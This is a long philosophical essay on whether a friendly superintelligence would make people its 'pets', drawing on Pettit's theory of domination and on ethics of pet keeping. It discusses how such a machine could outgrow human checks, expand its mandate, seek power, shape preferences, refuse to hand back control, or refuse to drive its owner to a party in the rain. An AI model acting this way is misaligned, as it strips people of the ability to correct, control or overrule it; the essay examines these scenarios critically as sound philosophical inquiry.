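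Isaiah Berlin's theory avoids this result. He compared our options to doors and thought freedom requires all of them to be open, including those we don't want to go through. Closing the road would therefore make Joan less free even if she didn't want to travel. But Pettit thinks open doors aren't enough if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will. If the road is open today and the machine could close it tomorrow, Joan is free on Berlin's theory but not on Pettit's. Pettit calls his theory "republican" because the idea goes back to the Roman republic.

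Pettit defines domination as the power to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misleading someone about it. A superintelligence might never need to close a road to keep someone at home, because it could mislead them into deciding to stay.

Sparrow calls power arbitrary if its holder can use it without having to consider the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Such power needn't be cruel or erratic. Tax law interferes with Joan's choices, but it need not dominate her if she and her fellow citizens control the people who make it. Pettit thinks this control requires legal limits on what officials can do, ways to contest their decisions in the courts, the press and the streets, and elections to replace them. Someone who loses an argument about taxes can then put it down to bad luck, rather than having to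 conclude that she is ruled by people who don't care about her.

Pettit also suggests, as a rough test, that people are free if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear the other's power to interfere or to defer because of it. The test depends on whether they have such reasons, not on how they feel. A slave who boldly stares down his master still fails it, because the master can interfere with him as he likes, while a shy woman with secure rights passes even if she avoids people's eyes.

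### Why Sparrow thinks friendliness is not enough

AI researchers call the task of making a superintelligence care about people the "Friendly AI problem". Sparrow argues that solving it would still leave us with a master, and writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Joan lives well only because the machine wants her to, so she has a strong incentive to please it. She may also find it hard to plan if she has to worry about how it will react.

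One objection is that a friendly machine's power wouldn't be arbitrary, because it would interfere only in our interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Suppose the machine closes the road because it has detected an unstable hillside. The closure is good for Joan, but on Pettit's theory it is compatible with her freedom only if she could effectively contest it.

The machine might instead ask people what they want and then carry it out, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool for achieving our own goals, but he thinks power must be "hostage to reason". By this he means that a government has to persuade its citizens, who can stop it, and ultimately overthrow it, if they remain unpersuaded. Most writers on superintelligence assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If they are right, citizens could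 not stop the machine, and Joan's vote would have an effect only while the machine chose to follow it.

Finally, engineers might build the machine so that it never wanted to harm us. Sparrow replies that a machine able to harm us if it ever wanted to would still dominate us. He argues that we would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to act against our interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine with that limit would be a genuine agent. He also thinks it would be dangerous to fix the machine's goals permanently, because its idea of our interests might differ from ours.

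The danger of fixed goals is serious, because a machine that could never revise its goals could never correct a mistake about what Joan needs. The doubt about agency is less convincing. Luck points out that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and this doesn't make us less able to act for ourselves.

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that algorithms have no will and so can't be dominating agents. That is plausible for a program that decides who gets a bank loan, where the bankers hold the power, but much less plausible for a superintelligence. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve its goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of the world, and he applies this to town councils and states as well as to people. Joan's machine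 would easily qualify, whether or not it was conscious. If it merely carried out its makers' orders, its makers would be the ones dominating Joan.

### Whether a power that nobody uses is domination

Suppose the chance that the machine will ever turn on Joan is one in a billion. As Goldwater explains, the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer measure unfreedom by how likely interference is, so they could say that Joan is freer than almost anyone alive today. Pettit thinks freedom depends on status instead. In his view, Joan either has the protected standing of a free person or is under someone's control, even if they never interfere with her.

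The political philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that Pettit's theory would make everyone unfree. Joan's neighbours could drive her out of town if they all decided to, so on this theory they seem to dominate her already. Pettit answers by distinguishing an existing agent that can interfere with you from one that could come into existence. Joan's neighbours might one day become a mob, but they aren't acting together now and don't know that they could count on one another. The superintelligence already exists and knows what it can do. Joan therefore has two reasons for concern. The machine might harm her, which matters less as it becomes less likely, and she is in its power, which Pettit thinks matters however unlikely the harm is.

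It is hard to tell how much the second concern should matter when the first has almost gone. A human master may lose his temper, fall into debt or leave his slaves to a crueller son, so we never see human power without the risk of abuse. Suppose Joan's brother had a legal document that let him confine her to a nursing home, and she was certain he would never use it. She would probably still want him to tear it up, which suggests that being in someone's power matters a little in itself. But she would lose nothing if he did, and I doubt many people would take their arthritis back to be rid of such a document.

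Someone like Wozniak may not mind being dominated. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's reply to Carter and Kramer leaves him with a dilemma. One option is to concede that domination doesn't limit people's freedom if they regard it as consistent with their best interests. Wozniak could then be both a pet and free. But Pettit has good reason to resist this option, because it resembles saying that a prisoner can free himself by coming to like his cell. If Joan approves of the machine only because she has never known anything else, her approval may be an adaptive preference. If she has thought about the alternatives and still approves, her approval counts for more, though it doesn't give her any control.

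Pettit also thinks people can be dominated without knowing it. The machine might run Joan's town so discreetly that she believed the council was in charge. If she found out twenty years later, she would be right to conclude that she had been less free than she thought, even if her life had been no worse in any other way.

Kolodny, by contrast, thinks our main complaint about having a master is that it makes us another person's inferior, and that only natural persons can be superior to us in this way. If so, Joan can be under the machine's power without being its inferior, and she may be spared the humiliation that a servant feels before an aristocrat. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable. Pettit replies with Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband has legal power over her. He says that on Kolodny's account her husband's goodwill would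 be enough, whereas Nora needs the law to change. This reply works well for Nora because we know how to change marriage law, but there may be no similar reform for Joan.

### Whether we should also hope there is no God

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. As Luck sets it out, the argument runs as follows:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
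3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
4. We should therefore not want one to exist.

Sparrow's argument seems to apply equally well to a perfectly good God. God could interfere in any of our choices, and we could not overthrow him. He might listen to our prayers, but we couldn't make him act on them, and nobody can look God in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right, we should hope God doesn't exist, even if we believe he does. Luck expects this to trouble anyone who would welcome God's existence.

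Sparrow could accept the conclusion. Some atheists are glad that, in their view, no being with unlimited power is watching over them. He could also question the comparison, since he allows that we might be free under a being that couldn't want to act against our interests. Luck's God is good by nature and cannot have immoral desires. But a good God might still act against our interests to protect somebody else, so the comparison still holds if God is good to everyone and not devoted only to us.

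The two cases also differ because people are deciding whether to build a superintelligence, whereas nobody decides whether God exists. If Joan resents being in the superintelligence's power, she can complain about the people who put her there. Healey and Pepper similarly object on behalf of pets that people created the dependence that now seems to justify control. So we might welcome a good God and still object to a company that built something nearly as powerful without asking us.

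### Stopping an atrocity

Luck also asks us to compare two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people develop technologies that transform them. The people become decadent and afraid of losing their luxuries, and they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. In the first future, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity ends up destroying or dominating all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can do so when appropriate, and it stops the attack.

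The second future is clearly better, although the machine dominates us in it. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as we can have under a ruler that would interfere only when interfering was right. Such a ruler would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child a little too harshly, because preventing this small wrong wouldn't be worth the loss of freedom. Luck compares this to Gheaus's view that parents should keep some dominating power over their children, but he doesn't claim that adults are like children.

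But we can prefer the second future without giving up Sparrow's first premise. In the first future, humanity has a dreadful power over everyone else, so someone who cares about domination has a very good reason to want that power ended. The machine's power over us may then be the lesser evil, but it would still be an evil, just as imprisoning a murderer takes something from him even when it is justified.

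The example also justifies only the power to prevent an atrocity, not the power to decide whether Joan may leave town. A human court can have a power this limited because other institutions stop it from going further. But a machine that could hold back a civilisation capable of conquering the galaxy could certainly stop Joan from leaving. Luck's ruler would have to limit itself, and we would have to trust its judgement about when to interfere.

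### Who decides what the right reasons are

Suppose the machine closes the road and tells Joan that this will prevent a disaster in forty years. She asks how, but the explanation is too complicated for any human to follow. Is the machine acting for the right reasons?

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes two problems that Joan might have here. People may lack the tools to inspect the machine's reasoning, a problem that better research could solve. Or they may be able to inspect all of it and still not understand it, as could happen if the machine is useful because it thinks in ways that people can't. By contrast, a patient reader can eventually follow a judge's 200-page ruling, even if it is difficult.

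Being right about the disaster would not by itself entitle the machine to give orders. Rost cites what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing more gives someone the right to rule. Joan's doctor knew far more about arthritis than she did but could not order her to take the pills. Luck's example of the burning cigarette avoids this difficulty because everyone can see that the parent is doing something terrible. But we would most need a superintelligence's judgement when we couldn't see the reason for ourselves.

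Joan might judge the machine by its results instead. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought an authority was legitimate if obeying it helped people do what they already had reason to do. People don't have to follow its reasoning if they can assess its record, as they do with central banks. Rost considers this the most promising way to defend rule by a superintelligence, but sees two difficulties. The machine might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could influence the measures people used to judge it. Joan can tell that her hands no longer hurt, but it is much harder for her to tell whether closing the road prevented a disaster.

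People might try to keep control by giving the machine a limited job, reviewing its mandate every few years and reserving the right to shut it down. Rost replies that a right to override the machine is worth little if people can't exercise it in practice. The machine's mandate would also tend to grow. If it managed the water supply well, the town would have good reason to let it run the hospitals, and then perhaps the schools. People could end up with very little left to decide, even if each decision were democratic and sensible.

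Rost thinks Pettit's theory assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that we need new theory for a superintelligence. That seems only partly right, because the theory already clearly implies that Joan is dominated, though its usual remedies may not help her. Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems might check one another. This would be safer than one system, but Joan would depend on a balance of power among machines she couldn't control.

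Someone must also choose the values the machine starts with. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) discusses the worry that letting experts choose them could amount to domination. It argues that when an AI's built-in values restrict its users, the AI may be only a tool people use to coerce them. On this view, Joan could have a complaint against the company that trained the machine. A public vote on its values would be fairer, but if nobody could change the machine afterwards, her grandchildren would live under values they had no part in choosing.

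People might also lose control without anyone taking it from them. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines a well-meaning AI that puts humanity under something like a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for a person who can't make them well. People hand over one decision after another because the machine makes better ones, until they forget how to make their own. Someone who hasn't planned a journey or read a contract for twenty years will struggle to contest anything, even if she keeps every legal right to do so.

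Krook compares such people to the "happy slaves" whom slaveholders in the American South described, and argues that nobody deprived of freedom can be truly happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His testimony shows how badly slaveholders misread the people they owned, but not that Joan couldn't be happy. Krook's case doesn't depend on her being unhappy, because she could be perfectly happy and still object to being unable to overrule the machine.

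### Whether Sparrow shows that it is bad to be a pet

Sparrow writes that "to be a pet is to be enslaved", but he assumes this more than he argues for it. Pettit's definition of domination fits Ruby, since her family can interfere as they please in choices she could otherwise make. Luck uses Pettit's example of a horse that isn't free even when its rider lets it go where it likes, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. But Cochrane thinks being unfree is bad for a horse only if it causes something like frustration or pain.

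Pettit developed his theory for people who can know their rights, argue about laws and demand to be treated as equals. His test of looking others in the eye is hard to apply to Ruby because she looks her family in the eye every day, even though they could have her put down. That power may give her good reason to fear them, but she can't think about that reason or resent it. To show that her position is bad for her, Sparrow would need an argument like Healey and Pepper's, that control over one's own body and surroundings is good even for animals that don't plan their lives.

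Sparrow also says that dogs and cats work to please us so that we will feed them. The experiments with street dogs and tame foxes suggest this is too cynical, at least about dogs. If Joan flattered the machine because she was afraid of it, her life would be worse than Ruby's in that respect.

None of this refutes Sparrow's conclusion about people. Cochrane thinks that freedom matters for its own sake to people but not to dogs, so he could consistently keep a dog and refuse to become a superintelligence's pet. Comparing Joan to a pet makes her position sound degrading, but Sparrow's argument is about power and would be just as strong if he called her a subject or a ward.

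He concludes that we should reconsider AI research if it might really lead to superintelligence. Luck compares the decision to boarding a plane when the best possible outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives. Nobody would board that plane if staying at home were safe, but people who stay at home also get ill and die, and some might accept a master in return for a cure. Sparrow allows that there could be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks we should see this as a threat and not a promise. The case for refusing is much stronger if we can get most of the benefits another way. A less powerful AI that people could switch off might also have cured Joan's arthritis.

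## What carries over from pets to people and where the comparison fails

Suppose people build the more powerful machine anyway, and Joan ends up in its care. She remembers the town before it took over, with its potholes and council meetings, whereas Ruby has never known anything but life with her family. Their positions differ in other ways too:

| Feature | Ruby | Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the dependence, and why | Breeders, mainly to give people company and help | The people who built the machine and came to rely on it, mainly for their own benefit |
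| Whose interests the arrangement serves | Her family's as well as her own | Hers and her neighbours', if the machine is as friendly as it seems |
| Who needs whom | She needs her family, who could manage without her | She needs the machine, which may at first need people to maintain it |
| Capacity to reflect, consent and contest | She can go along or refuse, but can't think about being a pet | She can do all three, but may not understand the machine's reasons or be able to stop it |
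| Knowledge of earlier independence | None | Her own memories, which her grandchildren will lack |
| Chance of exit | Another household or the street, if she could get there | Anywhere the machine doesn't control, if such a place remains |
| Control over reproduction | Her family decides | People decide, unless the machine steps in |
| Control over character | Breeders shaped her ancestors, and her family trained her | Other people shaped her, but the machine could shape her grandchildren |
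| Whether the kept designed the keeper's motives | No | Partly, since engineers tried to make the machine friendly |

Most of these differences favour Joan, but they may not last. After a few generations, nobody may know how to run a town.

### What views about pets imply for people

Philosophers developed their theories of pet keeping with animals in mind, so we have to infer what they imply about Joan. This is easiest with Cochrane, who defends pet keeping on the grounds that most animals can't plan their own lives. Joan can, so his argument doesn't justify the machine in keeping her, however well it treats her. His argument also counts against raising her grandchildren as contented wards, just as it counts against raising a child to be a gymnast.

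His view gives less protection to a neighbour with severe dementia who can no longer plan his life. The machine's control would harm him only if it made him frightened, lonely or otherwise worse off. But human carers already control his life in much the same way, and a machine that could answer the same question any number of times might do it better.

Francione's argument about property hardly applies, because nobody can sell Joan, but his argument about dependence might. On Abolitionist Approach, he says we should care for the domesticated animals alive now but produce no more. If that rule covered people, Joan's neighbours should stop having children once they could no longer manage without the machine. Francione could avoid this conclusion by saying that people have a right to reproduce, which he denies to animals, or that their dependence is recent enough to undo. Still, few would think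 that a couple in Joan's town wronged their baby by having her. If they didn't wrong her, a lifetime of dependence on a powerful keeper can't by itself make it wrong to create someone. Francione's case against breeding dogs would then have to rest more on why people breed them, and it would apply in full to a machine that bred people to be obedient.

A friendly machine might satisfy Healey and Pepper's two rules about power better than a dog owner does. It might want nothing from Joan, so its power could rest entirely on her interests and her neighbours'. It would also pass the Source Constraint if an earthquake destroyed the town's water supply and only the machine could restore it, because it wouldn't be to blame for the emergency. But if it had let the town's engineers forget how to run the waterworks so that people would need it, it would be like Anna pushing the child into the pond.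 A company might also create that need by selling the town a service that nobody could later do without. The machine would then be blameless, and Joan's complaint would be against the company, which might have no more control over the machine than she does.

Even if the machine satisfied both rules, the complaint about control would remain. Joan surely has at least as much interest as a dog in controlling her own body and surroundings. Depending on a single provider for everything would also put her at risk. But unlike Ruby, she could agree to the arrangement. Her agreement would count most if she understood the terms, had a tolerable alternative and could change her mind.

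Donaldson and Kymlicka would make domesticated animals citizens and treat wild animals as sovereign. If people still govern themselves, Joan is more like a wild animal than a domesticated one. A superintelligence that respected human sovereignty would leave human governments in charge rather than make her its citizen. It could still offer to cure arthritis, as one country offers another medical aid. If it built cities of its own and people lived in the gaps, as pigeons do in ours, they would be denizens, with little claim on its help.

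Donaldson and Kymlicka propose citizenship for animals who no longer have a life outside human society. It would be perverse to domesticate people to make them citizens, but citizenship might be the best remedy left for Joan's great-grandchildren, who would already be domesticated. The machine would owe them health care, a share in public decisions and help in working out what they wanted. Unlike animals, they could tell the machine what they wanted in words, but they might still be unable to understand its laws.

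### Whether dog owners must accept becoming pets

People often justify their power over animals by saying that humans are more intelligent. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), an article by the animal rights group Rise for Animals, quotes Sam Tucker of Open Paws on the danger of training an AI to think the same way. If greater intelligence is enough to justify keeping an animal, it would seem to justify a superintelligence keeping us.

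Better defences of pet keeping depend on the animal's own abilities and interests, not on how it compares with its keeper. Cochrane asks whether the animal can plan a life. The Prindle Institute article says that slavery is wrong in itself, because humans have a strong interest in autonomy, but rejects the same claim about pet ownership. Joan can plan her life and has that interest whether she lives with her brother or with a superintelligence. So someone can consistently keep a dog and refuse to become a pet. Sparrow can't easily take this position, because he says that to be a pet is to be enslaved. He would presumably have to object to keeping Ruby as well, or explain why enslaving a dog matters less.

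Cochrane draws his line just below human beings, which is a little suspicious because he is human himself. A superintelligence might have an ability that we lack and conclude that our plans are as simple as Ruby's wish for a walk. McMahan discusses a related problem in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*. He thinks the possibility of enhancing people's minds makes it harder to keep our beliefs about the moral status of animals and humans consistent, though it may help explain why people are inviolable. The superintelligence's extra ability might give it interests that Joan doesn't have, but it wouldn't take hers away, just as people's capacity to suffer from shame doesn't take away Ruby's interest in avoiding pain.

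### Whether a wide gap in ability would make adults like children

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has compared people facing a far more intelligent AI to a three-year-old facing an adult, who can get the child to do almost anything. Krook, who reports the comparison, thinks such an AI would naturally take on a parent's role. But the power to influence someone isn't a right to overrule them. Parents have the right to hold a three-year-old back from a road because she doesn't yet understand traffic. That justification wouldn't apply to an adult like Joan, who would still understand traffic if a more intelligent machine took over her town.

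Krook also writes that a superintelligent system would be "entirely justified" in putting humanity under a conservatorship, because people would make worse decisions than it would. He doesn't argue for this, and it is hard to reconcile with his claim that no reward can make up for losing autonomy. As he says, courts typically treat conservatorship as a last resort, for people who can't protect their own interests. They don't give the best fund manager control of our savings just because he would invest them better than most of us would.

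His main example is the singer Britney Spears. From 2008 to 2021, her father controlled her finances, work and daily schedule, and whether she could marry and have children. During those years she toured the world and performed complicated shows, so she could clearly manage some parts of her life very well, whatever the court thought of her judgement in other parts.

Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, would drop the usual view that a person is competent if her abilities reach a certain threshold. Before overruling someone's decision, he would weigh how much it would harm her, how much it matters by her own values, how seriously overruling it would infringe her autonomy, and how well she can decide.

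Krook imagines a self-driving car that refuses to take its owner, Joan, to her best friend's birthday party because it is raining. By den Hartogh's standard, the danger counts in favour of refusing, but the party matters to Joan and she knows what rain does to roads, so the car should probably take her there slowly. It would have a much better case for stopping her if a bridge on the way were about to collapse and there were no time to explain. The machine's intelligence is relevant because it lets the machine foresee more harm. Joan could still lose a great deal of freedom, since a machine that foresees nearly everything will nearly always foresee some harm that counts in favour of stopping her.

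A machine could also shut Joan out of politics without overruling any of her decisions. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* starts from the common belief that adults are entitled to set up political institutions too complex for children and some cognitively disabled people to take part in. By the same reasoning, people with greatly enhanced minds might be entitled to set up institutions too complex for the rest of us. If a superintelligence did this, Joan could no longer take part, even though her own abilities hadn't changed.

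But the United Nations conventions that Kymlicka and Donaldson cite already give children and disabled people rights to participate, so the common belief is open to challenge. Joan could also appeal to Healey and Pepper's Source Constraint. If the machine had needlessly made the town's affairs impossible to understand, it couldn't use her confusion to justify ruling her.

### Choosing for people who are not yet born

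Suppose the town holds a referendum before the machine takes over. Everyone understands the terms and votes yes, so Joan and her neighbours have little reason to complain about the machine's power afterwards. Thirty years later her granddaughter Nell, who had no vote, wants the town to run itself again.

Palmer's objection to the supposed contract between humans and domesticated animals applies here, because Joan's consent can't bind Nell, just as a wolf's couldn't bind Ruby. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) makes the similar argument about digital government in general that those who will live with today's decisions have not agreed to them and can't yet take part in making them.

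Taken alone, this argument would also count against inherited constitutions, since no child consents to the one her grandparents adopted. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* has a better argument about decisions that later generations can't readily reverse. If Nell and her fellow citizens could repeal an old law but choose to keep it, its authority now comes partly from them. The machine gets no authority from them in this way if it will stay in charge however they vote.

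The town could set a time limit. Rost notes that the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and immediately resigned. But Roman dictators had to live among people who could judge what they had done and punish them for staying too long. Rost argues that several checks on a superintelligence would fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to assess its work. A thirty-year limit would therefore help Nell only if the machine still chose to honour it.

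A bad choice could also last much longer than a human dictatorship. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that advanced AI could help a regime make its values permanent. Without rival states, a global government might keep the same constitution for an extremely long time.

Nell's complaint also faces the non-identity problem. If the town had voted no, her parents might never have met, so she may owe her existence to the decision she objects to. But like Otto the French bulldog, she can still have a complaint about what happens to her once she exists. If the machine refuses to give up power when she and her neighbours ask, it wrongs people who are already alive.

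Voting no would have affected future people too. Nell might have grown up with a disease the machine could have cured. Still, a town can usually reconsider after refusing the machine, but may not be able to after accepting it. This is a good reason to start with arrangements that people can reverse, and to keep training engineers who can run the waterworks without help.

### Learning to like the machine

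Nell might never ask for the power back, either because the machine governs well or because it has changed what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that any design affects what people come to want, so a machine that Nell talks to every day can't avoid affecting her preferences. It also notes that institutions sometimes change preferences on purpose. Health services try to make people want to smoke less, for example, on the grounds that addiction and misinformation have distorted their preferences.

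This reasoning could be dangerous because the machine could use it as an excuse to treat Nell's wish for self-government as another distorted preference and try to cure it. A smoker can ask for help and check her doctor's advice against other evidence. Nell's treatment would be acceptable only if she knew about it, could refuse it and could later change her mind.

Some evidence already suggests that people's liking for an AI changes as they get used to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers altered a language model's internal activity to change how strongly it sought a relationship with its users. Relationship-seeking AI was most appealing in single conversations, but users grew to like more functional versions over time. Developers usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, so they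 may be selecting for an appeal that fades. Dawkins's hens were also slow to choose what they later preferred. But Nell would have known the machine all her life, so a few weeks of testing could not show what she would have wanted without it.

People changed dogs by breeding as well as training them, and a machine could change humans in a similar way without forcing anyone. Krook reports that Tinder is testing AI-powered matchmaking and that Bumble's chief executive is exploring chatbots that date one another to find compatible users. A machine that ran such a service for centuries could keep introducing contented, obedient people to one another. The couples would choose freely, as sheep might choose mates from a flock that people put together.

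Breeding people for such traits would be slow, even if it were as easy as breeding foxes for tameness. Most of Trut's foxes were still outside the tamest class after ten generations, and ten human generations would take at least 200 years. Schooling and daily company would work much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that new technology could let people shape the preferences of future generations, and a machine might then be able to do the same.

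We could test Nell's contentment by letting her spend a few years in a town that people still ran. If she kept wanting to go home, we would have more reason to trust her preference. But the test would require some towns to stay independent, and it couldn't show whether a preference that the machine had bred into her was good for her. Ruby's inherited liking for people seems to do her no harm, but an inherited liking for being ruled would be more worrying in Nell if, as Cochrane thinks, running her own life is good for her.

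Cochrane's view is less helpful if the machine eventually breeds people who can't plan their lives at all, because they would have no more interest in liberty for its own sake than dogs do. They also couldn't say that the breeding had made them worse off, since without it they would never have existed (the non-identity problem). The machine might still have violated a conditional duty like the one for dog breeders, provided that people who can run their own lives live better than people who can't. By contrast, if the machine used schooling to stop ordinary children from developing this ability, it would harm them, and Cochrane could object on their behalf.

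### Whether a machine would treat us as we treat animals

Joan's machine is friendly by assumption. Some writers try to predict how a real superintelligence would behave from how people treat animals, with mixed results.

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose a "Shepherd Test" of how an AI treats less capable agents. They name it after the shepherd, who protects the flock but sometimes culls a sheep. The AI gets a score from 0 to 1 for each of the following:

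- how far it uses the weaker agents for its own goals
- how far it controls what they do
- how far it cares for them without direct benefit to itself
- how much priority it gives to its own survival

To pass, an AI must score well above 0.5 on use, control and survival, and reach a threshold for care that lies between two limits Bouneffouf and colleagues don't specify. A farmer who raises lambs kindly and then eats them could easily pass, but someone who gave a stray dog a home and wanted nothing in return would fail. Bouneffouf and colleagues also write that an AI that passed would recognise the risks of "domesticating" humans and actively avoid such asymmetries, but they don't explain how it could do this while scoring high on control. The test may be a reasonable description of what shepherds do, but passing it would be poor evidence that Joan's machine was safe.

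They suggest testing a household robot that shares a home with a small cleaning robot, a toy robot that often breaks down and a simulated pet that needs charging. The designers would reward the household robot only for how well the household runs, then see whether it helped the others. But neglecting a simulated pet harms nobody, so a robot that let one run down might still look after Joan, just as someone who throws away a broken doll may be kind to children.

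In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) lists eight moral principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold. He is highly confident in six of them, though he calls these judgements subjective and says there is no empirical evidence for the principles. One of the six is that a superintelligence would treat us well in the hope that its own more powerful successor would treat it well. But people have known the Golden Rule for thousands of years and still keep hens in cages. Another is that a superintelligence would put its own needs above ours. If he is right about both, it might treat us much as a decent owner treats a dog, kindly but putting its own needs first.

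A gloomier article from Rise for Animals quotes Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks an AI might take the resources people need without hating them. A news anchor interviewing him compared this to putting down poison for ants in her kitchen. Her comparison is about indifference to pests, so it tells us little about pets. The article then suggests that AI might farm humans, because it learns from text in which people justify exploiting animals. But that text also contains arguments for animal rights and many accounts of people caring for the weak, and the article gives no reason to expect a machine to learn only the worst lessons. People farm pigs to eat them, and it isn't clear what a superintelligence would want from farming humans.

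*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Animals compete for resources, so natural selection gave them a drive to dominate their rivals, whereas people select AI systems for usefulness. On this account, AI now resembles a dog more than a dog's owner. But selecting a machine for usefulness doesn't guarantee that it will care about its users, just as a hen that lays well isn't necessarily happy. A machine might also seek power as a means to some other goal. Rost cites a proof by Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategies for most goals tend to acquire and keep power. In any case, Joan's machine could dominate her, in Pettit's sense, without wanting to.

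People might have some protection while AI systems still depended on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans and AI as populations that evolve together. In the model, AI's dependence on people can favour helpful AI and, under certain assumptions, keeps AI from driving the human population to zero. But AI lineages can evolve to need people less. People may also stop selectively maintaining the helpful systems, since everyone benefits from work that only some people do. Ruby's family never depended on her for survival, so people would start with an advantage she lacks, but they could lose it.

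The surest protection would be to make the machine want what is good for us, though this could wrong the machine. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales worries about people shaping an AI's desires as they would shape a tool. He compares this with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which the state gives babies of the Delta caste electric shocks after showing them flowers, so that they grow up hating nature and don't waste time on it. The comparison isn't exact, because engineers needn't destroy anything the machine already likes. But if a machine can be wronged at all, making it devoted to people so that they don't become its pets looks a lot like breeding a dog to be devoted to her owner.
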